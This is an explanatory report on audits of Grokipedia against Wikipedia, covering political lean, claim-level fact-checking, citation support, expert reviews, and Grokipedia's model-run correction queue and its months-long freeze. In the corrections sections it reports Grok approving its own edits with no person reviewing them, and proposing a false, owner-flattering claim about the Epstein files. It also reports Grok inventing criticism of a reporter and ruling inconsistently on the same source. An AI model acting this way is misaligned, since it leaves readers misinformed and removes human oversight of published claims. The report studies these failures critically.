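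The third approach measures political lean. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians, past and present. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probabilities that its author supports conservatives and that its author supports liberals. An article's lean is the average difference between the two. For example, Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a bill restricting abortion. Grokipedia's version of the sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier gave it a probability of nearly 1 of having a conservative author.

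Of the Republican biographies, 89% leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Democratic biographies didn't move on average, and about half went each way. Koch and Posztos explain the difference with the politicians' voting records in Congress, which political scientists summarize as a score from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). For the 1,022 politicians with such a score, the change in lean from Wikipedia to Grokipedia was roughly

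shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A conservative with a score of 0.6 moves right by about 0.20, and a liberal with a score of −0.6 moves left by about 0.07. At −0.3, in the range where many Democrats fall, the shift is almost zero. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' differences instead of favoring a party, perhaps because Grok describes each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. There was no detectable extra shift for Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent heavily.

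The constant in the formula deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. A politician with a score of zero moves right by 0.067, so the data show a shift to the right as well as a stretch of the spectrum. If Grokipedia only stretched the spectrum around its center, Democrats would move left about as far as Republicans move right.

Koch and Posztos concede that their classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing one. It may classify a neutral sentence about a senator's campaign against abortion as conservative because of its subject. This may be why their result seems to conflict with Vlahos and colleagues' finding that socially liberal politicians got less favorable treatment on Grokipedia. An article can describe a liberal politician's positions at length, in words that liberals use, and still dwell on the politician's scandals. Triedman and Mantzarlis give a possible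 example in Grokipedia's introduction to the Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, which mentions the backlash after she called Israel a "racist state". The studies also covered different countries, so the conflict may have other causes.

Hadad and colleagues used a model to identify praise in the opening sections of articles. They found more praise on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, and less emphasis on controversy, for several figures on the American right, including Trump and Marco Rubio. These pages were exceptions, and framing was otherwise fairly similar across the two sites.

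Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline in these comparisons. Its news sources lean left, and Vlahos and colleagues' models rated almost 30% of its articles on politicians as biased. They also cite earlier research that found Wikipedia tends to associate right-of-center public figures with more negative sentiment. Mehdizadeh and colleagues add that men and some parts of the world are overrepresented among its editors, and that requiring published sources favors people who already find it easy to get published. Musk's complaint about bias has some support. The evidence that Grokipedia fixes the problem is much weaker, because its articles are either close to Wikipedia's or, on average, further from neutral by most of these measures.

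### Why copied agreement isn't confirmation

Suppose a developer wants only well-supported claims, so they accept a date if two encyclopedias give it. If each encyclopedia gets 5% of dates wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about a given date only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), and their wrong dates will rarely match. If one copied the other, both will be wrong 5% of the time and their dates will always match. If half of the dates are copied and half are independent, both will be wrong about 2.6% of the time, roughly ten times the rate a developer who assumed independence would expect.

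Grokipedia is much closer to a copy of Wikipedia than to an independent work. If both give 1887 as the year the Harrow Bridge opened, their agreement may be no better evidence than Wikipedia's article alone. The copy may even be harmful. If Wikipedia's editors correct the year and Grokipedia keeps the old one, a program that counts sources would find one source for each year.

Software that removes near-duplicates should catch a word-for-word copy like the article on the Mejia power station. A rewritten article shares far fewer phrases with the original, so it is likely to stay in the dataset as a separate document, even if every date in it came from Wikipedia. Grok rewrote articles on the most heavily edited subjects most often, so copied facts are especially hard to recognize there.

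New footnotes don't prove that an article is independent of Wikipedia either. A model can take a sentence from Wikipedia and attach a different source, which may not support it, as the Feist example shows. Even when Grok writes an article from scratch, it may repeat what it learned from Wikipedia in training. Without access to Grok's training data, outsiders can't measure how often this happens.

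Grokipedia can also influence Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. After Grokipedia's launch, the pages with a counterpart there got more views and more human edits, and editing increased more where the two articles differed more. Some volunteers may have checked Grokipedia's version and improved Wikipedia's with good sources. Others may have copied claims from Grokipedia without checking them, which would make the two encyclopedias agree more without any new evidence.

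Disagreement between Wikipedia and Grokipedia can be more useful than agreement. If Wikipedia dates an event to 1878 and Grokipedia dates it to 1887, at least one is wrong, and there is reason to check a county history. If both give 1887, a developer should count them as one source unless a footnote leads to a document that relied on neither. A claim that appears in Wikipedia, Grokipedia and a shared conversation with Grok may seem to have three sources when all three repeat one volunteer's typo.

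## Claim-by-claim audits of human-written and machine-written articles

To find out how much of an encyclopedia is true, an auditor has to check its claims one at a time. Text similarity and source ratings can't show, for example, whether the Harrow Bridge opened in 1878 or 1887. Language models have made it practical to check claims across thousands of articles, although they make mistakes in the checking.

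### How an audit works

A sentence often contains several claims. "The Harrow Bridge, a steel bridge, opened in 1887" contains two, and one may be right while the other is wrong. The auditor therefore has a model rewrite the article as a list of short statements, each naming its subject so that it makes sense alone. The list omits opinions and vague statements.

Next the auditor looks for evidence. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, searched only for the name of the article's subject. A search for a full claim, such as "Harrow Bridge opened 1887", would be more likely to find pages that repeat the year even if it is wrong. They used two kinds of evidence: Wikipedia's article on the subject, and up to three pages from other websites, chosen mainly from a list of 133 that includes Britannica, government sites and scientific journals.

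A judge, either a person or a model, then labels each claim supported, refuted or insufficient. "Refuted" requires evidence that contradicts the claim. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the label is "insufficient", however unlikely the claim seems. The method goes back to FActScore (2023), which used two labels and checked claims against Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) added Google searches, and VeriScore (2024) added the third label.

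Suppose an auditor takes ten claims from a machine-written article on the Harrow Bridge and compares them with the county history.

| Claims | County history | Label |
|---|---|---|
| River, length, material, designer, builder and cost (6 claims) | Same facts | Supported |
| Opening year of 1887 | 1878 | Refuted |
| Designer's birthplace, first coat of paint, weather at the opening (3 claims) | No mention | Insufficient |

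With *s* supported claims, *r* refuted and *u* insufficient, out of *N* in total, the measures are

true rate = *s* / *N* = 6/10 = 60%

false rate = *r* / *N* = 1/10 = 10%

unverifiable rate = *u* / *N* = 3/10 = 30%

precision = *s* / (*s* + *r*) = 6/7 ≈ 86%

Precision excludes claims that the evidence doesn't cover, so an article with one supported claim and nine invented ones on subjects nobody has written about would have a precision of 100%. The true rate has the opposite weakness, since thin evidence lowers it even when the claims are correct.

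A second paper on the same project, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), includes a real example of ten claims from a machine-written article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The judge found that Wikipedia supported four of the claims and contradicted none, which gives a precision of 100% and a true rate of 40%. Other websites supported five of the remaining six, so the same article has a true rate of 90% when both kinds of evidence are counted.

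### An encyclopedia written from memory

Saeed and Razniewski built LLMpedia to study the knowledge stored in language models without relying on preselected questions. They had each model write an article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush without looking anything up, and mark terms that might deserve their own articles. Software removed duplicates and generic terms such as "engineer", and the model wrote articles on the rest, marking more terms as it went. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced about a million articles this way, and two open models, from Meta and DeepSeek, produced about 120,000 each. OpenAI's models cost about $3,500 to run, including the audits.

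The researchers then drew 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's articles at random. Wikipedia covered the subjects of 567, and for those articles the true rate was 68.4%, the false rate 1.2% and the unverifiable rate 30.5%. They also sampled articles by how many links separated them from Bush, since subjects tend to get more obscure with distance.

| Links from Bush | Articles checked | True | False | Unverifiable |
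|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The fall of almost 29 points between the second link and the sixth has much better support than the fall from 94% to 56%, because the 94% is based on only ten articles.

Saeed and Razniewski conclude from the low false rate that this is "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem". The audit can't show that, because a judge can refute an invented birthplace only if the evidence gives the real one, and Wikipedia's articles on obscure subjects are often short. Limited evidence therefore lowers both the false rate and the true rate. The second paper is more cautious and says the unverifiable claims may be either real knowledge or plausible invention. Even if the judge made no mistakes, the share of correct claims in the random sample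 could be anywhere from 68% to almost 99%.

Of the 433 sampled subjects that Wikipedia lacked, 311 had usable pages on other websites, and the true rate on those was 57.6%. The other 122 had nothing to check against. Saeed and Razniewski warn that some of LLMpedia's subjects may not exist.

They also contrast the 68.4% with scores above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. But every exam question has an answer key, so every answer can be marked right or wrong. If the 30.5% of claims without a verdict were mostly correct, the model's knowledge could be as good as its exam score suggests.

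The judge was gpt-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model. A human expert reviewed 99 of its verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 with each label, and agreed with 88% of the "supported" verdicts, 82% of the "refuted" ones and 94% of the "insufficient" ones. This agreement is decent support for the true rate but much weaker support for a false rate near 1%, because supported claims are much more common than refuted ones. If one in 33 claims labeled "supported" were false, the false rate would rise from 1.2% to about 3.3%.

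The published figures for this check are also inconsistent. If the expert agreed with 82% of the 33 "refuted" verdicts, the expert considered at least 27 claims refuted, but the paper gives the expert's total as 24. The false rate was 4.5% in a preliminary trial of 500 articles with the same writing settings and judge, but 2% or less at every distance from Bush in the main run, so obscurity can't explain the difference. It seems safest to say a few percent of the claims are demonstrably false.

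In the same trial, when GPT-5-mini first wrote a list of facts about the subject and kept those it was fairly confident of, the false rate fell from 4.5% to 3.6% and the unverifiable rate from 6.0% to 3.4%. Saeed and Razniewski left this step out of the main run because it added a third to the cost. Letting the model reason for longer raised the false rate to 8.2%. They think the extra reasoning produced speculative details.

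### LLMpedia and Grokipedia on the same subjects

For a direct comparison, Saeed and Razniewski took 1,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily edited subjects that also had Grokipedia articles. GPT-5-mini wrote its own article on each subject from memory, and the judge checked up to ten claims from each article.

| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| True rate against Wikipedia | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| False rate against Wikipedia | 0.8% | 1.8% |
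| Unverifiable rate against Wikipedia | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| True rate against other websites | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| False rate against other websites | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Average length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |

Surprisingly, LLMpedia, written from memory by a small model, did better than Grokipedia, which appears to have used search tools and is worded much more like Wikipedia. Saeed and Razniewski take this as evidence that resembling Wikipedia doesn't make a text reliable. That seems right, but the test exaggerates LLMpedia's lead.

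Most of the 6.9-point gap in true rate comes from unverifiable claims. A correct fact that Grok takes from a newspaper lowers Grokipedia's true rate if Wikipedia doesn't include it. The gap shrinks to 2.9 points when claims are checked against other websites. That is only about twice the standard error, judging by the spread of scores between articles, so chance could account for much of it. Checking against Wikipedia can also make both encyclopedias look more accurate than they are, because a mistake counts as supported if Grokipedia copied it from Wikipedia or GPT-5-mini learned it from Wikipedia in training.

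Article length also affects the comparison, because ten claims amount to one for every 200 words of LLMpedia and one for every 740 words of Grokipedia. A short article can keep to the best-known facts, while one almost four times as long has to include details that are harder to get right and to check. The judge model also picked the ten claims. If it favored basic facts from the opening paragraphs, it would have missed many of Grok's additions. A fairer test would use articles of equal length, or compare claims on the same points.

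Grokipedia's false rate is better evidence against it, because a claim can't be marked false just because evidence is missing. The rate was more than twice LLMpedia's with both kinds of evidence. The judge was least reliable on this label, but it judged both encyclopedias. Grokipedia's articles are also longer, which makes the difference worse for anyone who uses whole articles. If both encyclopedias have about the same number of claims per thousand words, a Grokipedia article contains about eight times as many false claims as an LLMpedia article.

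A true rate also doesn't measure slant. In another experiment, Saeed and Razniewski had models write about the same subjects in the role of a left-leaning, a conservative and a neutral author. In articles on Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning versions used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per thousand words than the conservative ones. For the same model and topic, precision differed by at most 3.6 points between any two of these roles. All three versions could pass an audit, since each may contain only true statements and still leave out what the others emphasize.

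### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

Wikipedia's own accuracy needs a different test. One option is to compare its articles with each other, because when two of them contradict each other, at least one is usually wrong. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 facts at random from a November 2024 snapshot of the English edition. Their program, CLAIRE, searched the rest of Wikipedia for conflicts with each one. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 5.0%, which would mean tens of millions of contradictory facts across the encyclopedia. The rate could also be higher, because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

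One of their examples concerns the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier. He became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table on another Wikipedia page dated the title to 1492, the year he was born. A fact-checker who found the table first could have confirmed the wrong date and stopped there.

Wikipedia sometimes contradicts itself, which weakens every audit that uses it as evidence. Semnani and colleagues found that in FEVEROUS, a dataset for testing fact-checking programs, 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported by Wikipedia were contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia. The LLMpedia audit used one Wikipedia article per subject, so its judge could not have noticed conflicts with other articles.

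The 3.3% contradiction rate could be higher or lower than the error rate. If each contradiction sets a correct fact against a wrong one, only about half of the 3.3% are false. But a mistake about something covered in only one article, as an obscure bridge may be, contradicts nothing and isn't counted. The researchers also give rates by subject, from 5.6% for mathematics to 17.7% for history. These are hard to reconcile with the overall rate, and 23 confirmed cases are too few to divide among subjects, so they are at best weak evidence that history has more contradictions.

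In a larger collection of 331 contradictions, mostly found by searching Wikipedia's "vital articles" for likely conflicts, 55% involved numbers. In almost a quarter of all the contradictions, the numbers differed by exactly one, and they were often years. People are good at judging such conflicts once they see both passages, but finding them by hand is slow. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines and chatbots of their choice. CLAIRE alone was much less reliable. Given one contradictory fact and one consistent one, it ranked the contradictory one as more suspicious about 75% of the time. It ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

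### Whether the footnotes hold up

An auditor can also check an article against its own footnotes. This involves three tests, and an article can pass one but fail another.

| Test | How to check | How the Harrow Bridge article could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Look it up | The footnote cites a county history that nobody wrote |
| The source supports the sentence | Read it | The county history is real but gives 1878, not 1887 |
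| The sentence is true | Compare it with independent evidence | The county history itself misprints the year |

A true sentence can also have a bad footnote or none. According to Tuquero (2025), in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, Grokipedia's article on "Monday" closely matched Wikipedia's but had dropped all 22 references. The article on the "culminating point", an idea of the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, cited the wrong chapter of a real book. These faults made the text harder to check, though no less true. Ratings of cited websites, such as those Triedman and Mantzarlis used, don't replace any of the three tests.

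Many Wikipedia sentences have no footnote to check. In September 2025, more than 550,000 English articles had at least one "citation needed" tag (Sáez Trumper, 2026, *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*).

The sources Wikipedia cites often don't support the whole sentence they are attached to. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) split 1,485 biographies into claims. They checked claims from cited sentences in the body of each article against the cited sources that are free to read online, and found no support for 26.5% of them. They checked claims in the introduction, which editors often leave without footnotes, against the body, and found no support for 19.3%. These unsupported introductory claims were often dates and places of birth or death.

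The 26.5% isn't an error rate, because Walden and colleagues left out printed books and paywalled articles, which may contain the missing support. Wikipedia's editors also often put one footnote, or several together, at the end of a paragraph to cover several sentences. GPT-4o-mini, which made the judgments, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but that agreement was only moderate. The human annotators scored 0.54 on a trial set of 160 claims, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

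The way a citation is checked can greatly change the result. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that checking only the beginning of a cited passage can multiply the apparent share of unsupported claims several times. It also describes a checker set to catch 90% of bad citations in a test made from mismatched passages of the same paper. At the same setting, the checker caught only 37% of unsupported claims labeled by people, which were harder to detect. Developers who use such a checker to filter training data need to test it on the kind of mistake the data contains.

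In machine-written text, real sources that don't support the sentence citing them now seem to be a bigger problem than invented sources, which get the most attention. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students write for Wikipedia, ran 3,078 of the students' new articles through an AI detector, which flagged 178. Staff checked the flagged articles and found invented sources in only about 7%. More than two-thirds failed verification because the cited sources were real and looked relevant but didn't contain the information. These figures cover only articles the detector flagged, so they don't show how often careful use of a model would produce the same problems.

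*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found a similar pattern when three models answered unsolved questions in biomedicine. Nearly all the citations from two of the models were real. The third, GLM-5.1, invented some, mostly identification numbers for clinical trials. Of the 4,649 real citations from all three, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% led to the wrong paper. A second model judging the same citations put the share leading to the wrong paper at 10.6%. Citing the wrong paper had no detectable connection with whether the answer was otherwise well grounded, so a wrong citation is weak evidence that the sentence citing it is false.

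Most of these results can't be used to rank Wikipedia against machine-written articles, because each study used its own test. An older study of WikiCrow, which the nonprofit research lab FutureHouse built to write articles on human genes from scientific papers, is an exception. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski and colleagues (2024) gave experts 375 statements from WikiCrow's and Wikipedia's articles on the same genes, in random order and without saying where each came from. The experts found that 13.5% of WikiCrow's statements had a citation that didn't support them, compared with 24.9% of Wikipedia's. Another 3.5% of WikiCrow's statements lacked a needed citation, compared with 13.6% of Wikipedia's.

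This is good evidence that a machine-written reference work can have better citations than Wikipedia, at least when the model bases each passage on scientific papers. Genes are a favorable subject because they have a large research literature and few volunteers to maintain their Wikipedia articles. FutureHouse was also testing its own product. The experts graded whether the cited sources supported each statement, so a statement that accurately repeated a mistaken paper would have passed.

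FutureHouse's later work shows that grounding does not ensure accurate interpretation. In 2025 its spin-off, Edison Scientific, released Kosmos, which reads papers, analyzes data and writes research reports. Outside scientists judged about 79% of a sample of its statements accurate, but only about 58% of those that combined or interpreted findings.

Experienced Wikipedia editors reviewed articles written by STORM, a 2024 Stanford system that searches the web and then writes Wikipedia-style articles. They liked the organization better than that of a simpler system's articles, but found that STORM carried over bias from its sources and connected unrelated facts. Wikipedia's rule against original research forbids such connections, even if each fact has a good source.

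### Reviews by people who know the subject

Someone who knows a subject well can spot errors that a model given three web pages would miss. Nature's reviewers checked scientific articles this way in 2005, and several people have since checked Grokipedia, often starting with the article about themselves.

Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, checked the Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles about his career in journalism for *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026). He counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article and none in Wikipedia's 700-word one. At Grokipedia's error rate, a 700-word article would have four errors.

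Only seven of the 32 errors were hallucinations, meaning details that Grok seemed to have made up, such as an award from Manhattan College and a claim that PolitiFact began by checking a race for mayor of Tampa. The digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield advises against assuming that every AI error is a hallucination. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Requiring a source may prevent an invented award, but it doesn't help when the source is wrong or Grok misreads it.

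The second article, which had too many errors for Adair to count, described him as a baseball player who spent 19 years in the minor leagues, managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970, and then founded PolitiFact. Grok had merged him with another Bill Adair, who died in 2002. Saeed and Razniewski found similar errors on Grokipedia, including a politician combined with a basketball player and three people named Martin Schmidt combined in one article. Claim-by-claim checking is poorly suited to catching this mistake because each sentence may be true of somebody and cite a real source, and a search for "Bill Adair" could bring up evidence for both careers.

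The count of 32 errors also shows that checking ten claims can reveal little about a long article. If the article on Adair's journalism contains 560 claims, or one for every ten words, and each error is in a different claim, a random sample of ten would contain no errors more than half the time.

Adair is unusually well qualified to judge these articles, but he knew which encyclopedia he was reading, and one biography can't establish an error rate for the whole site. His verdict was not entirely one-sided. He found Wikipedia's article accurate but thought it dwelt on trivial events, neglected larger ones and included no criticism of his work. He thought Grokipedia showed that AI is good at finding details on obscure web pages.

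Errors may also cluster in one part of an article. In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, the New York Times reporter Charlie Savage (2026) found that the basic facts of his biography were accurate but the criticism of his work was not. In a follow-up post, *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, he wrote that Grok had made up articles and episodes. He thinks it was trying to find conservative objections to his reporting. An audit that sampled only claims about his education and employers would have found a high rate of true claims.

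The result was better on a less political subject. *Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse* (2025) was written by a specialist in the modern revival of that kind of poetry, whose work Grokipedia often cites. The review found no outright inventions and much that was true, but called the article "dangerously almost accurate". A reader without that background would be unlikely to notice the mistakes among so many correct statements.

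Professional fact-checkers make mistakes too. PolitiFact's November 2025 review of Grokipedia, by Tuquero, counted as an error an article's statement that the physics prize is traditionally the first presented at the Nobel ceremony. The statement was correct, and PolitiFact has since removed the item and added a correction dated December 5.

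## How Grokipedia handles corrections

Adair and Savage could both list what was wrong with Grokipedia's articles about them, but neither could edit the text. Readers can only request changes, which Grok, the model that wrote the articles, accepts or rejects.

### From a highlighted sentence to a decision

Suppose a reader wants to correct the opening year, 1887, in Grokipedia's article on the Harrow Bridge. The reader highlights the sentence, clicks "Suggest Edit" and fills in a form summarizing the change. According to Hart's December 2025 report for The Verge, *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, the form also has optional fields for new wording and sources. Grok reviews the suggestion and, if it accepts it, makes the change itself.

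Each article has a public log of suggestions. According to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026), a suggestion starts as "in review", becomes "approved" or "rejected", and ends as "implemented" if Grok makes the change. Grok's reasons appear beside the decision.

Grokipedia's edit log was hard to use from the start. Hart saw a counter showing 22,319 approved edits across the site, but found no way to see which pages they were on or who had proposed them. An article's log didn't show where the text had changed, whereas Wikipedia lets readers compare any two versions of an article side by side.

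Users who have described the system mention no way to appeal to a human. A reader whose suggestion is rejected can submit another, but Grok reviews that one too. On Wikipedia, an editor who loses an argument can ask uninvolved editors to weigh in.

People began using the form quickly. Hadad and colleagues collected 13,116 suggestions that 4,506 people made on 4,730 pages between October 27 and November 24, 2025. On pages edited on both sites, Wikipedia's editors tended to follow news such as deaths and appointments, while Grokipedia's contributors focused on Elon Musk and his companies, Hitler, Putin, COVID-19 and climate change. The researchers caution that the period was early and short, but if the pattern holds, readers will suggest few corrections to articles on obscure subjects, such as a county bridge, and finding the mistakes in them will mostly be left to Grok.

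### Grok's suggestions to itself

Grok also proposes edits, which it then reviews. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University analyzed Grokipedia's public feed of edits and published the results in February 2026. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok's suggestions rose sharply in December and came to make up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of people's. At those rates, about three of every four accepted changes involved no person. DiResta and Robertson later found that Grok's automated accounts made a lower share of suggestions, 57.8%, but their sample included months after those accounts became inactive.

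Grok rejected a third of its own suggested edits, which shows that its review doesn't simply approve everything. In one case, it suggested adding to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's article that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host. It then rejected the addition as a minor personal conflict, as many human editors would have.

The acceptance rates don't show whether Grok's decisions were right, though. Three very different reviewers could each accept 70 of 100 suggestions.

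| Reviewer | Good suggestions accepted | Bad suggestions accepted | Bad share of accepted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 0% |
| Catches half of the bad ones | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 36% |
| Picks at random | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 50% |

Someone would have to check random samples of accepted and rejected suggestions against sources to find out which of these Grok resembles. CJR gives individual examples but reports no such check. The small gap between two-thirds and 70% doesn't show whether Grok favors its own suggestions, because they may be better or worse than people's.

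An edit that Grok proposed to Musk's article on January 31, 2026, shows why the check is needed. More files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had come out the day before, and they mentioned Musk several times, but Grok proposed adding that the Epstein files had never mentioned him. CJR doesn't report whether Grok accepted the suggestion. If it did, a false statement about the encyclopedia's owner was published without anyone else reading it first. A model that lacks the latest news when it writes a sentence may still lack it when it reviews the sentence a few minutes later.

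### The invented criticism of Charlie Savage

Savage's case shows what a correction could require. Grokipedia claimed that in early August 2020 a National Review writer accused Savage of quoting selectively, in a July 30 New York Times article, from the plea agreement of Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer who had doctored an email. According to Savage, neither the Times article nor the National Review article exists, and Clinesmith didn't plead guilty until August 19. In the real dispute, later that month, Savage criticized the National Review writer, Andrew McCarthy, and McCarthy conceded the main point. Grokipedia's footnote for its version cited that concession.

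A reader using the pseudonym Virginia Belmont, who had already suggested more than 100 edits to Grokipedia, offered to try to fix the article. Belmont first gave Grok a link to Savage's blog post about the errors and asked it to confirm them and correct the article. Grok refused on the grounds that the request was too vague and that the post was self-published by the article's subject and had no independent confirmation.

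Savage thought this reasonable as a general policy, but pointed out that it can't work for invented events, because no newspaper prints a notice that an article never appeared. Grok put the burden of proof on the person who wanted the sentence removed. Under Wikipedia's rule, an editor could have deleted the accusation simply because its footnote didn't support it.

Belmont tried again with a single accusation and added a Justice Department press release that gave the date of the plea. This time Grok deleted the passage. It also called the blog post reliable because it came from the subject of the article, though it had earlier given that as one reason not to trust the post.

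The second request was narrower and had better evidence, so there was good reason for a different decision. There was much less reason for Grok to reverse its assessment of the same source. The press release helped only because the invented story happened to contain an impossible date. If Grok had placed the accusation in September, there might have been no document to contradict it.

Savage then submitted more requests and eventually got Grok to fix or delete most of the false claims. The system worked, but Savage was a well-known reporter who knew exactly what had happened and was willing to experiment. A politician could use the same approach to remove a true accusation by denying it in a blog post and finding a date that doesn't seem to fit.

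Other readers have also received inconsistent rulings. Hart describes a request to verify a statement about low birth rates and the fall of Rome in the article on Musk. Grok rejected it as unnecessary, then accepted a similar request in different words and added the kind of information it had just rejected. Grok also ruled separately on each edit about how to refer to Musk's transgender daughter, which left a mixture of names and pronouns on the same page. Wikipedia's editors are inconsistent too, but they can point to a written policy or an earlier discussion and ask others to follow it. Hart found no guidelines for contributors on Grokipedia, so someone whose request is rejected can do little except reword it.

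### Speed and detail

Grokipedia's system has advantages. It gave every suggestion some review before publication, and did so faster than any staff of human editors could. DiResta and Robertson cite the Tow Center's finding that the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes. A correction on Wikipedia usually appears even sooner, but a second person may not look at it for a long time.

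Grok had approved 76.5% of the suggestions classed as factual updates before the system stopped in April 2026. Some of its rejections also kept false claims out of articles. Hart found that it had repeatedly turned down requests to understate the number of people who died in the Holocaust.

The form also suits people who find mistakes about themselves. Wikipedia's rules on conflicts of interest discourage them from editing their own biographies, which is why Adair left Wikipedia's article alone. Savage was uneasy about requesting changes on Grokipedia, but felt it was different because Grok, not the subject, made the decision.

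Grokipedia can go into more detail than Wikipedia, where an article is only as thorough as its volunteers have time to make it. Despite all the errors in articles labeled as fact-checked by Grok, Adair thought Grokipedia added content and context that Wikipedia often lacks. Savage found that Grokipedia's biography gave fuller basic facts than Wikipedia's. In the interview *Grokipedia’s Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026), the researcher Renée DiResta called Grokipedia's biography of her "two-thirds fantastic and one-third insane". All three are already fairly prominent, so their opinions are better evidence of Grokipedia's depth than of good coverage of obscure subjects.

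### The freeze

DiResta noticed in 2026 that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. To check whether Grok was only avoiding sensitive subjects, DiResta and Robertson suggested adding that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had gone public. Other users had been suggesting the same thing since the day after the June 12 sale. All of these requests were still in review.

DiResta and Robertson found no decisions on suggested edits to Grokipedia from the three months before their August 5 report. On the article about ChatGPT, for example, Grok approved 12 suggestions on April 24, the day they arrived, and decided none that arrived later. Grokipedia publishes no ranking of its pages, so the researchers typed the 10,000 most common words from its titles into the search box and collected the popular pages it suggested, more than 300,000 in all. They then examined 225,496 suggested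 edits across 34,519 pages.

The researchers counted 13,002 unresolved suggestions. People were still submitting about 216 a week on these pages, or roughly 3,200 between April 24 and August 5. Unless the two figures cover different things, most of the backlog was probably there before the freeze.

Grok could have been changing articles without using the stuck queue, so DiResta and Robertson checked copies of them in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. About 480 pages had copies from before and after April 24, and the body text hadn't changed on any of them. If these pages were typical, it is unlikely that more than about 0.6% of the site had changed between copies. This is good evidence of a general halt in editing, though a page last copied in May could have been edited in July.

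DiResta and Robertson wrote that they didn't know whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had abandoned the project. They argued that junk submissions weren't the cause, partly because 97% of suggestions were labeled as factual updates. That label only describes the kind of change, so a vandal's false date could carry it too. Their better evidence is that Grok's automated accounts had stopped making suggestions, in stages, between March and mid-April, before the queue froze, which points to a cause inside the company.

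xAI announced nothing, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating* reports that it didn't respond to questions from The Verge. One frequent contributor wrote on X that an apparent xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but had no news. After the report came out, Grok told an X user that edits had halted while the model was being reworked. DiResta suspected that Grok was repeating the coverage of her own findings, as Klonick and colleagues record, so its answer is poor evidence of the cause.

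Wikipedia's volunteers filled in when ClueBot NG went down. Grokipedia also had willing volunteers. Thirteen people made 42.6% of all human suggestions, and one of them submitted more than 8,000. But they could only add suggestions to the queue, because none of them could edit articles. Anyone who copied Grokipedia in July got the text as it stood in April, with no notice that it was that old.

### Accepted edits relabeled as rejected

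The same investigation also found that the software had changed the status of suggestions Grok had already accepted to "rejected" in the log, with the message "Highlighted section not found." Each suggestion is tied to the passage that the reader highlighted. On March 14, 2026, xAI seems to have had much of the encyclopedia rewritten, and many of those passages disappeared.

DiResta and Robertson could tell that logged decisions had changed because the Tow Center had saved the earlier ones. In the Tow Center's copy, Grok had approved ten suggestions for the article on the actress Prunella Scales in the week of the launch. The live log later listed nine of them as rejected, although the article seemed to include the requested changes. The public feed that the Tow Center had used was gone by early March, so nobody could make another copy that way.

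If the log lists the correction of the Harrow Bridge's date as rejected, an auditor using the log to judge the article could conclude that Grok had kept the date as 1887, even though the article gives 1878. Acceptance rates calculated from the live log will also be too low, and the 76.5% figure may be too, depending on how the researchers treated the relabeled suggestions.

### After the restart

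Grokipedia began updating again in late September. Монахова, in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, reported on September 30 that Grok had checked the pages on Barack Obama and Musk. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) added that it was processing readers' suggestions again. A day later, IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) described version 0.3, which had a new logo and redesigned home and live-edits pages.

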